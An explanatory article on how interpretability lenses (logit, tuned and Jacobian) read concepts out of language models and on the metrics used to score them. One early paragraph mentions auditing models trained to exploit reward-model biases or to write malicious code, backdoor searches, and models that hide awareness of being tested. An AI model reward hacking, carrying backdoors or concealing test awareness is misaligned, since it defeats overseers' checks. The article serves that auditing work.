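# Readout metrics such as mean reciprocal rank, and what they show about the concepts a language model computes

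## What does it mean to read a concept out of a language model?

Readout metrics score how well a researcher can recover a concept from a language model's internal activity. The researcher takes the numbers the model produces partway through its processing, converts them into a ranked list of words, and finds the expected word's rank. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over many test prompts, of 1 divided by that rank. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which the word is among the top k. Researchers use both scores in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Much of the recent work with them follows from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a new way of making the ranked lists.

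Researchers want to read concepts out of a model because some questions require an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For example, a capable model completes the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red". If it works this out in two steps, it first has to identify the planet as Mars. Researchers who could detect Mars inside the network could follow reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

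The other motive is auditing, which means checking a model for aims or habits that its answers do not reveal. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the readings of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They found "secretly" and "trick" in the readings of a model disposed to write malicious code. Others have since tried the same lens on related problems. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies lenses to the search for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks whether the probability that the lens gives to chosen groups of words can predict when a model recognises that it is being tested but does not say so. An auditor usually has no list of right answers to compare the readings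 with, and so needs to know what a high-ranking word is evidence of.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 of them. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

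$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention, one part of the layer, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, while the rest of the layer processes each position separately.

In the example prompt, the vector above the last word, "is", starts out encoding little more than that word. By the last layer, it has to contain the information the model needs to predict "red". Between these points, attention must bring in information from "color", "planet", "fourth" and "Sun". If the model takes the two-hop route, some layers will also turn part of that information into a representation of Mars.

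The model's last step makes lenses possible. The model rescales the final vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The vector at layer 20 has as many numbers as the final vector, so a researcher can multiply it by the same matrix.

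### Three lenses

A lens is a method for turning an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The list at one layer and one position is a readout. The three most common lenses in the literature differ in what they do to the activation before applying the unembedding.

The logit lens does nothing to it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, simply applied GPT-2's own output step to earlier layers:

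$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The model's true output is $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + \sum_{k \geq \ell} F_k(h_k))$, so the logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero. It assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the final layer, which isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist noted, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same answers, and give nonsense under the lens. Ordinary training makes such a network less likely. Layers only add to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

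How well the assumption holds depends on the model and the depth. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also systematically biased towards certain vocabulary items, and in most layers its average output differed from the model's by around 4 to 5 bits. They attributed these problems partly to later layers, which may add something far from zero on average that the logit lens leaves out, and partly to drift in the representation, which means the same feature may look different at different depths.

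Their tuned lens has a remedy for each, a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ for every layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over tokens and the model's final one. This assumes that a layer's content is best described as an early version of the model's final prediction.

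That assumption is awkward for the Mars prompt, a multi-hop prompt whose steps run color, Mars, red, because the final prediction is "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on this prompt. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, with Mars lower in the list at some layers. The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". They also found that in the early layers, nearly all of the difference between the two lenses comes from the tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

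Belrose and colleagues argued on the other side that training does not reward the tuned lens for learning anything the model has not learned, because the training target is the model's own output. They also found that removing the directions the lens relies on most tended to have an outsized effect on the model's output too. Both points seem sound, but they concern the final prediction. A lens can track that prediction faithfully and still fail to show an intermediate concept such as the planet.

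The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect of a small change. Suppose that someone nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at every later one. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it: each entry gives how far one number in the final vector moves per unit of change in one number of $h_\ell$. There is a separate Jacobian for every pair of source position $t$ and target position $t'$, and because the model is nonlinear they all change with the prompt. The J-lens takes their average, written here with $p$ for the prompt and $L$ for the final layer:

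$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \geq t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over source positions, over the current and all later target positions, and over one thousand sequences of 128 tokens of ordinary text. (Their code adds up the effects on the target positions and then averages over source positions and prompts. *REVEAL* (2026), which builds on the lens, warns against replacing that sum with a mean, which would change how much weight each source position gets.)

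Besides reducing noise, the averaging helps separate what an activation generally makes the model say from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the two. On the example prompt, the later layers turn a planet into a colour, so a nudge towards Mars would make "red" more likely, and a lens built from this prompt alone would tend to read Mars as "red". Such colour questions are rare in a thousand unrelated texts, so the average should reflect the more general tendency, which is that activity in the Mars direction makes the word "Mars" more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

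The J-lens assumes that one fixed linear map per layer can approximate everything the later layers do, and that the concept is in a form that generally makes the model more likely to say a word for it. The J-lens can also only return single tokens from the vocabulary. "Mars" may be one token, but "photosynthesis" is several, and the best result for it was "phot". If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens, which is why *U-Space* (2026) describes the step from the logit lens to the J-lens as replacing an identity with a mean Jacobian.

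On the multi-hop prompt, the J-lens gave the whole sequence: "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues report that it also recovers known intermediates more often than the other two lenses on larger sets of prompts. But its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switch to the model's prediction of the next token.

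It helps to know what decides a word's rank. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works it out for models that use the common RMS normalisation, $\text{norm}(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $\Gamma$ is a fixed rescaling of each coordinate and $r(z)$ measures the size of the vector. Since $r(z)$ is the same for every token, it cannot affect the order, and neither can softmax. With $u_w$ as the unembedding row for word $w$, what remains is an inner product:

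$$\text{score}(w) \propto \langle d_\ell(w),\, h_\ell \rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\, u_w$$

The direction $d_\ell(w)$ is the lens vector for the word. (Gurnee and colleagues define it without $\Gamma$, as a row of $W_U J_\ell$.) Mars ranks first when the activation has a larger inner product with the Mars vector than with the vector of any other token in the vocabulary. Its rank therefore depends on the other tokens' vectors as well as its own.

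### Linear probes

Before lenses became common, researchers mostly looked for concepts with probes, and many still do. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation:

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

The function $g$ turns the raw scores into a prediction. To probe for Mars, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts about planets, label each with the right planet, and train $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ to predict the label.

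A probe needs labels and tests only for the property its designer chose, though that property doesn't need a convenient one-word name. A lens takes no concept labels and ranks the whole vocabulary, including words that nobody thought to look for. The tuned lens is something of a hybrid, since it is a map trained on the model's own predictions instead of concept labels, and Belrose and colleagues call it a probe.

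Research on probes is older than research on lenses, and it ran early into a problem that lenses share. High probe accuracy shows that a property can be recovered from an activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and consider it improper to claim from probe accuracy alone that the model uses the property.

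### When has the model computed the concept?

What a researcher would like to establish about Mars is that it is a computed intermediate. That takes three conditions:

1. The activation encodes Mars.
2. The model derived Mars from the input, here from "planet", "fourth" and "Sun" together.
3. Later layers use Mars in producing "red".

An activation can encode a concept that the model has not worked out. Suppose the word "planet" slightly raises the scores of all the planet names in a model, and raises Mars the most because it is popular. Mars would then rank high in the readout whether the prompt said "fourth" or "sixth", even though the model had not worked out which planet the prompt described.

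An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues illustrates the third condition. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never names, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four. They then swapped the Spanish lens vector for the French one. The model now named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. There were only eight passages, but the split between the first two tasks and the last two was nearly total. A readout score would have been similar for all four tasks,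 even though the swap changed the answers in only two.

Mean reciprocal rank and pass@k are passive metrics, which the researcher computes from activations without changing them. They measure only the first condition directly, and even that measurement depends on the lens's assumptions. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activation and observes the output. Ablation removes the component along one lens vector $v$, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\,v$. A swap, as in the Spanish experiment, measures how much of each of two lens vectors the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping spider for ant changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The equivalent test on the example prompt would be to swap Mars for Neptune and check whether the answer changes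 from "red" to "blue".

The dispute is over how far a passive score supports the second and third conditions without such a test. The J-lens supports them better than a probe does, because its directions come from effects on the output, so a high rank already carries some causal information. Barez and colleagues describe it as aimed at what the model is computing, whereas the other two lenses mainly show what the model is about to predict. But the effects are averages over a thousand other texts, so they give a reason to expect that the model uses Mars on this prompt without measuring whether it does. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face platform, makes the same distinction, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a lens can surface a concept without identifying the direction that the model computes with.

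There is even less evidence about how the model derives a concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, classes the J-lens with methods that find a model's variables rather than its algorithms, and expects it to reveal little about how the variables are computed. A swap doesn't show how the model arrived at Mars either, because it tests what happens once Mars is represented. Readings can help somewhat when there are several of them in a known order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later (with layers numbered by percentage of depth), and 49 only near the end, which is the order the sum requires. However, all three numbers had been rising in rank together through the layers before that, and Gurnee and colleagues patched activations at those depths before they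 called the ordering causal.

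## How are readout scores calculated?

A readout score begins with one activation. In the Mars prompt, a researcher might take the vector above the last word, "is", at layer 40 of 60, apply a lens to it, and count the tokens that score higher than "Mars". If there are two of them, Mars has rank 3. With $s_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $w$ for the expected token, the rank is

$$r = 1 + |\{v : s_v > s_w\}|$$

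The usual J-lens ranking keeps the length of each token's row in the unembedding, so a long row can move a token up or down the list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* divides out the lengths when it ranks whole phrases against single tokens, which can change the order for the same activation.

One rank is weak evidence about a lens, so researchers repeat the procedure over a set of prompts and combine the results. They first have to decide which token to look for, at which position, and in which layers.

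### Which token, and at which position?

The expected token should name a concept that the model needs, that the prompt does not contain, and that the model is not about to say anyway. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to meet these conditions: multi-hop questions like the Mars prompt, sums with several steps, prompts in several languages, rhyming couplets, prompts with misspelled words, and short passages that evoke something without naming it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a similar collection. One of its prompts describes a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing their phones at her, and the expected concept is "fame". The post's multi-hop and multilingual sets include only questions that the model answered correctly. That seems sensible, since a model that gets the planet question wrong may never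 have represented Mars.

Naming a concept in the prompt can raise its readout score, which skews a comparison if only one prompt names it. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured this effect while using the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, to test whether the language of a passage becomes more visible when the task depends on it. Each prompt had a table pairing four languages with arbitrary letters, then a passage in one of those languages, then an instruction. One instruction asked for the letter paired with the passage's language. A control instruction asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which doesn't require identifying the language. The language ranked higher under the first instruction, by 0.0891 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both prompts contained the table, so both named the language. When only the first prompt named it, the difference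 grew to 0.1126, about 26% more. A reader couldn't tell from the larger figure alone that part of it came from the wording.

The score also depends on which spelling of the concept is checked. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "Spanish" with and without a space in front. Mazaheri reports that on one model, one entry scored 0 out of 36 and the other 10 out of 36. Some concepts have no usable entry. In Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary, a digit with a space before it takes two tokens, so Mazaheri had to exclude every task with a number as its hidden concept.

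A common solution is to accept several tokens and keep the best rank among them. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which studies why models that search the web ignore what they find, does this with a set of tokens for each football club in its test questions. *Silent Dissent* (2026), on AI agents that give in to a majority, looks for the first token of each substantial word in a name. Accepting several tokens makes sense because the model could represent the concept in any of these forms, but it also makes accidental matches more likely. With three accepted tokens, the chance of finding at least one in the top ten by accident is up to three times as high as with one. *Silent Dissent* limits the problem by leaving out words such as "University" and removing any token that two of the compared names share.

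First tokens can also be ambiguous. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B reads a description of an event horizon, and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. This is presumably the first token of "black hole", but the lens would give the same token for "black coffee".

Gurnee and colleagues chose one position per prompt when they compared lenses. They were more lenient in another experiment, where they told the model to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. A trial counted as a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and any position. With 25 layers and a 20-token sentence, that would allow 500 chances per trial. Requiring first place makes up for some of this, but a rule with that many chances still needs a check, because the number of positions alone can produce hits. When the experiment left out the instruction, the same rule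 found the concept in almost no trials.

### From many ranks to one score

With $N$ test items, the mean of the reciprocal ranks $1/r_i$ is

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The measure comes from research on question answering. In the question-answering track of the 1999 TREC-8 conference, each system returned five ranked answers per question and scored the reciprocal rank of its first correct answer, or zero if all five were wrong. Search researchers still use the measure. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role* (2026), on finding precedents among Indian court documents, treats it as a quick indicator of whether a system ranks at least one relevant case near the top.

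Norbert Fuhr, who works on information retrieval, argued in 2017 that nobody should average reciprocal ranks, because a mean makes sense only if equal differences in score stand for equal differences in quality. Dropping from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, and so does dropping from second place to the bottom of an endless list. Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020 that researchers should not treat all of Fuhr's rules as absolute, because others in the field hold different views. Fuhr describes the scale correctly, but any average over ranks involves a judgement about how much each place is worth, so it seems more useful to ask whether that judgement suits the purpose.

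Studies of the J-lens have mostly used other summaries. Gurnee and colleagues, who injected concepts into a model and tracked whether it reported them, did use reciprocal rank, but they plotted the median over 100 concepts instead of the mean. Fuhr's objection doesn't apply to a median, which depends only on the order of the items.

Median rank, the simplest of the alternatives, is the rank that half of the items match or beat. *Retrieved but Not Read* and the LessWrong post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* both track it layer by layer. The median is easy to understand and extreme ranks hardly affect it, but it can improve enormously with no noticeable change in the readouts. If it falls from 20,000 to 1,000, the typical concept is still far below anything a person would read.

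Pass@k counts only what gets near the top:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\,|\{i : r_i \leq k\}|$$

The most useful $k$ for pass@k depends on how many words are read per layer, which might be ten for a researcher and only the top one for an automated monitor. Since any single $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, Gurnee and colleagues compute pass@k for a range of values and take the area under the curve, with $k$ on a logarithmic axis. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses the same score, with $k$ from 1 to 100, to test lenses on Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a recurrent state.

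With $K$ for the largest $k$, the normalised area is

$$A = \frac{1}{\ln K}\int_{0}^{\ln K} \text{pass@}k \;\, d(\ln k)$$

To see what one item adds, consider an item of rank $r$. It counts as a failure for every $k$ below $r$ and as a success from $k = r$ onward. Its own curve is therefore 0 up to $\ln r$ and 1 from there to $\ln K$, and the area under it is

$$\frac{\ln K - \ln r}{\ln K} = 1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln K}$$

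An item ranked beyond $K$ contributes 0. The score is the average contribution over the whole set. The next table compares these contributions with those for MRR, using $K = 100$.

| Rank of the concept | Contribution to MRR | Contribution to the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0 |

MRR mostly depends on how often concepts rank first or second. The area rises by the same amount for every tenfold improvement in rank, such as from 100 to 10 or from 10 to 1. An area of 0.5 could mean that every concept ranks tenth, or that half of them rank first and the lens misses the other half entirely.

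The formula is exact if the curve moves in steps. Software that joins the points with straight lines gives a slightly larger area, such as 0.92 instead of 0.85 for rank 2. The area also depends on $K$, so rank 10 gives 0.5 when $K$ is 100 but 0.67 when $K$ is 1,000. Areas from two studies are comparable only if both use the same $K$ and the same method of joining the points.

Wang and Reid also calculate a separate area for each of their six task families instead of pooling them. They call a lens better only if it wins on a majority of the families, which prevents one large or easy family from determining the result. However, this rule counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

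### Two lenses with the same MRR

Suppose two lenses read the same five concepts. Lens A ranks them 1, 2, 10, 500 and 20,000, while lens B ranks every one of them third. For lens A, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.002 and 0.00005. They add up to 1.602, and dividing by five gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.32. For lens B, every reciprocal rank is 1/3, so the mean is 0.33.

| Score | Lens A | Lens B |
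|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Median rank | 10 | 3 |
| pass@1 | 20% | 0% |
| pass@10 | 60% | 100% |
| Area, with K = 100 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The lenses have nearly the same MRR. But someone who reads the top ten words would find all five concepts with lens B and only three with lens A. Someone who reads only the top word would find one concept with lens A and none with lens B. Neither lens is better overall, and readers can't see this tradeoff if a paper reports only the MRR.

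The scores also differ in which improvements raise them most. Moving lens A's second concept from rank 2 to rank 1 would add 0.10 to MRR but only 0.03 to the area, while moving its last concept from rank 20,000 to rank 10 would add 0.02 to MRR and 0.10 to the area. For auditing, where the aim is to notice something unexpected, the second change seems much more useful because it reveals a concept that an auditor would otherwise miss. This is a reason to prefer pass@k or the area, though an auditor who has to read thousands of lists may reasonably care most about the top word.

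### The best layer or the average layer?

So far each concept has had one rank, but a model with 60 layers produces 60 ranks for Mars at the word "is", one per layer, and studies differ in how they reduce these to one.

Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered if it reaches the top $k$ at any layer. Wang and Reid likewise keep the best rank across all the layers for which they fitted a lens (63 in their main model), and they add a check restricted to the middle half. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* accepts any layer in a band of middle layers fixed before the test. The R-lens post and *Silent Dissent* average hits over layers, and *Silent Dissent* includes only layers in a band it registered in advance. *U-Space* reads a single layer, two-thirds of the way up, in every model and experiment.

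A best-layer rule raises the score even when there is nothing to find. Suppose that some word has a 1% chance of reaching the top ten at any one layer, for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, and that the 60 layers are independent. The chance that it gets there at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$$

So 45% of the items would be false hits if the layers were independent, while the average over layers would still be 1%. But layers are far from independent, because each one adds an update to a vector and leaves it mostly unchanged. A word that ranks high at layer 30 by accident will probably also rank high at layer 31. The true rate would then be between 1% and 45%, and the number of layers alone isn't enough to calculate it.

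Picking one layer for the whole test set, even after seeing the results, inflates the score less than picking a separate layer for each item. With 100 items and the same 1% chance of a false hit, the highest-scoring of 60 independent layers would typically show about 4.

However, averaging over all layers can lower the score of even a perfect lens. In the Mars prompt, the model moves from color to Mars to red, so a perfect lens would show Mars in only some of the layers and score poorly on Mars in the rest. Averaging also gives higher scores to lenses that find a concept early, which may not be what the researcher wants to measure.

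Lenses can compare differently depending on whether the score counts a hit at any layer or averages over layers. The R-lens is a version of the J-lens that changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network, to reduce errors in the early layers. On a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens but not until layer 14 with the J-lens. If a hit at any layer counts, both lenses score the same. If the score averages over layers, the R-lens can get credit for up to 12 more layers. The post notes that concepts usually turn up in later layers, where the J-lens reads them too, and recommends the R-lens more for tracking a computation than for detecting whether a concept is present. The R-lens's advantage should therefore shrink under the rule that Gurnee and colleagues use, except where the J-lens misses the concept at every layer.

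The inflation doesn't distort a comparison if the baseline is scored by the same rule. For its baseline, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* shuffles the ranking at random at every layer and then looks for a hit anywhere in the band, as it does for the real lens.

### What would chance give?

The simplest baseline is a lens that shuffles the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, every rank from 1 to 150,000 is equally likely, and the expected reciprocal rank is

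$$\frac{1}{150{,}000}\sum_{r=1}^{150{,}000}\frac{1}{r} \approx \frac{\ln(150{,}000) + 0.577}{150{,}000} \approx 0.00008$$

For a random shuffle, the expected pass@10 is 10 in 150,000, or 0.007%, and the median rank is about 75,000. Taking the best of 60 independent shuffles would raise the MRR to about 0.003, nearly 40 times that of a single shuffle, but this is still so low that almost any lens looks impressive by comparison.

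The trouble is that no real lens fails by shuffling the vocabulary. Much of a vocabulary consists of word fragments, pieces of code and scraps of other writing systems, which have little chance of ranking high in a prompt about astronomy. Ordinary nouns begin far ahead of them, and the names of planets further ahead still. Consider a lens that detects only that the text is about planets and puts the eight names at the top in random order. It has no information about which planet the prompt describes. Yet its expected MRR is

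$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.34$$

and its pass@10 is 100%. It beats the uniform baseline by a factor of about 4,000, and by MRR it also comes out slightly ahead of lenses A and B. This is where a 1% chance per layer becomes realistic. Under uniform shuffling the chance of reaching the top ten would be some 150 times smaller, but for a word that suits the topic it could easily be 1% or more.

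*J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a similar result. Setting all but 1% of the J-lens matrix to zero increased the number of layers where the lens won from 0 to 7 out of 11. But its top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever came first across 60 test prompts. Common tokens did well on median rank whatever the prompt was. The author found this by reading the lists, and the median rank alone would not have revealed it.

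A fairer baseline is how well a comparable wrong concept ranks, so *Silent Dissent* subtracts the hit rate of a control concept.

The score also depends on how many candidates are ranked. If a researcher ranks the expected concept against only three alternatives, random order gives an MRR of 0.52. A short list can still be the right choice. When Mazaheri scored Qwen3.6-27B's answers, accuracy was 14.4% when every token was considered and 95.5% when only the candidate answers were, because the model's top token was often a line break.

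### Percentiles, log ranks and matrix norms

To compare models with different vocabularies, a researcher can turn the rank into a percentile. Mazaheri uses

$$R = 1 - \frac{r - 1}{|V| - 1}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. First place gives 1 and last place gives 0. The difference of 0.0891 between the two instructions was on this scale. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens it amounts to about 22,000 places on average, so it must come largely from readouts in which the language ranked very low to begin with.

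Percentiles barely differ near the top of the ranking, where rank 1 and rank 25 are 0.0001 apart. Mazaheri therefore also recorded the log rank, $-\log_{10} r$, and a margin, which compares the log probability of the language with that of equally common words. The instruction made the most difference at layer 26 when measured by percentile, but at layer 41 when measured by log rank.

The scales disagreed even more when Mazaheri replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a prompt in another language and measured how far that language rose in the readout a few layers later. By log rank, replacing the residual stream at layer 39 had an effect 25 to 38 times as large as the largest one found anywhere below a window of middle layers. By percentile, the ratio was 1.1 to 2.7 and could not be distinguished from 1. In another comparison, the model was instructed to treat the passage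 as being in a different language. The true language then came out higher than in the control by percentile but lower by the margin. The scales were applied to the same activations, so a finding that holds on only one of them partly reflects the choice of scale.

Ranks do have an advantage over numbers that come from the lens matrix itself, such as the norm of $J_\ell$, which measures how large its entries are. It is tempting to compare norms across layers to see where the model is most sensitive. Mazaheri shows that this comparison has no fixed meaning. In most current models, a layer normalises the vector before working on it:

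$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Now choose any positive number $a_\ell$ for each layer, and build a second network with the residual stream $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$. Normalisation removes the scale, so $F_\ell$ receives exactly the same input as before. The second network only has to rescale what each layer passes on:

$$\tilde h_{\ell+1} = \frac{a_{\ell+1}}{a_\ell}\Big[\tilde h_\ell + a_\ell F_\ell(\text{norm}(\tilde h_\ell))\Big] = a_{\ell+1} h_{\ell+1}$$

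The final normalisation removes the last factor, $a_L$, and the two networks give identical answers to every prompt. Their lens matrices differ, though:

$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_L}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell, \qquad \tilde J_\ell\,\tilde h_\ell = a_L\,J_\ell h_\ell$$

The norm of the matrix can take any value, depending on the choice of $a_\ell$. This choice does not change the readout at any layer, because the normalisation that the lens applies before the unembedding removes the factor $a_L$. All ranks, and all scores calculated from them, therefore stay the same.

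Mazaheri checked this on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by doubling the stream from layer 20 upward. Output scores changed by at most 0.000014 and percentiles by at most 0.000004, which is rounding error. The average diagonal entry of the lens matrix exactly doubled at layer 19. An ordinary transformer has no component that could rescale the stream between layers, so the second network has a slightly different design, but the argument holds as long as it computes the same function. The result doesn't carry over fully to the tuned lens, because its learned constant would not grow with the stream and the lens would need to be fitted again for the second network.

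Having a good rank is also different from being in the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues define as the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To find which concepts an activation contains in this sense, an algorithm searches for the small combination of lens vectors that comes closest to the activation. Each concept has a coefficient, which is zero if the combination doesn't include it.

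Mazaheri compared the coefficients with the percentile ranks and found a Spearman correlation (a measure of how well two orderings agree) of only 0.24. The coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. One concept that ranked third was left out of the combination, while another that ranked 13,332nd was included. This can happen because lens vectors for related words overlap, so once the combination includes one of them, its near neighbours add little, however high they rank. A low-ranked word can be included if it accounts for something the others don't.

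The correlation also understates the agreement, because when nine values in ten are tied at zero and the ranks are mostly distinct, even perfect agreement would give only about 0.5. The coefficient has a weakness as a score too, since it changed by a factor of 9.1 depending on how many vectors the combination could include. Still, a study that measures ranks and then draws conclusions about the contents of the J-space has switched from one quantity to another. Mazaheri avoids this by calling the rank "lens visibility".

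A readout score does not measure influence on the model's answer either. In one experiment, Mazaheri replaced three components of the model's activity at layer 39 with activity from a prompt in another language. The three replacements raised that language in the readout by almost the same amount, measured in log rank (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but their effects on the model's preference for the corresponding answer were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35.

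## How well do current lenses recover concepts known in advance?

One way to test a lens is to give a model problems whose intermediate steps a person can work out beforehand, and check whether the lens recovers those steps. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts that others have since reused.

Each expected concept is a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The table gives an example of each kind. The sum comes from another experiment in their paper. The other prompts appear in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, whose test sets have similar content.

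| Set | Prompt | Expected concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars |
| Multilingual | lo opuesto de "grande" es (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Order of operations | ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 = | 21 |
| Association | a woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing their phones at her | fame |
| Poetry | A wagging tail came bounding through the fog, | dog |
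| Typo | We made a reservation at our favorite resturant | restaurant |

"Intermediate" describes some of these concepts only loosely. Mars and 21 are steps towards an answer, but "dog" is a word planned for the end of the next line, and "restaurant" corrects something in the text the model has just processed.

Gurnee and colleagues read each prompt at one position, counted a hit at any layer, and scored each lens by the normalised area under its pass@k curve.

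The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts.

The modest leads are somewhat uncertain. The multihop set has only 50 intermediates, so a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The uncertainty about the difference between lenses is probably smaller, because they were all tested on the same prompts. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens on all six sets is better evidence. If the two lenses were equally good and the sets independent, the J-lens would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six.

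The any-layer rule applied to all three lenses, so the inflation it causes should mostly cancel out when they are compared, though it may not do so entirely. A lens that shows the same ten words at every layer gets only ten chances at a hit per prompt, many fewer than a lens whose list keeps changing. The tuned lens tends to repeat the same words across layers, so it would miss some accidental hits as well as real ones.

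The J-lens has its largest advantage over the logit lens in the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on ordinary text and found that they almost never agree on the top token in the first third of the layers, where none gives meaningful readouts. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the J-lens begins to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses. Over this range, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors rises from near 0 to around 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely match. From about 62%, the logit lens also finds useful intermediates, and in the last few layers all three lenses converge on the next token.

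This probably explains some of the modest leads. If Mars is still visible at 70% of the depth, the logit lens can find it there, and the J-lens doesn't score higher for having found it earlier.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the output

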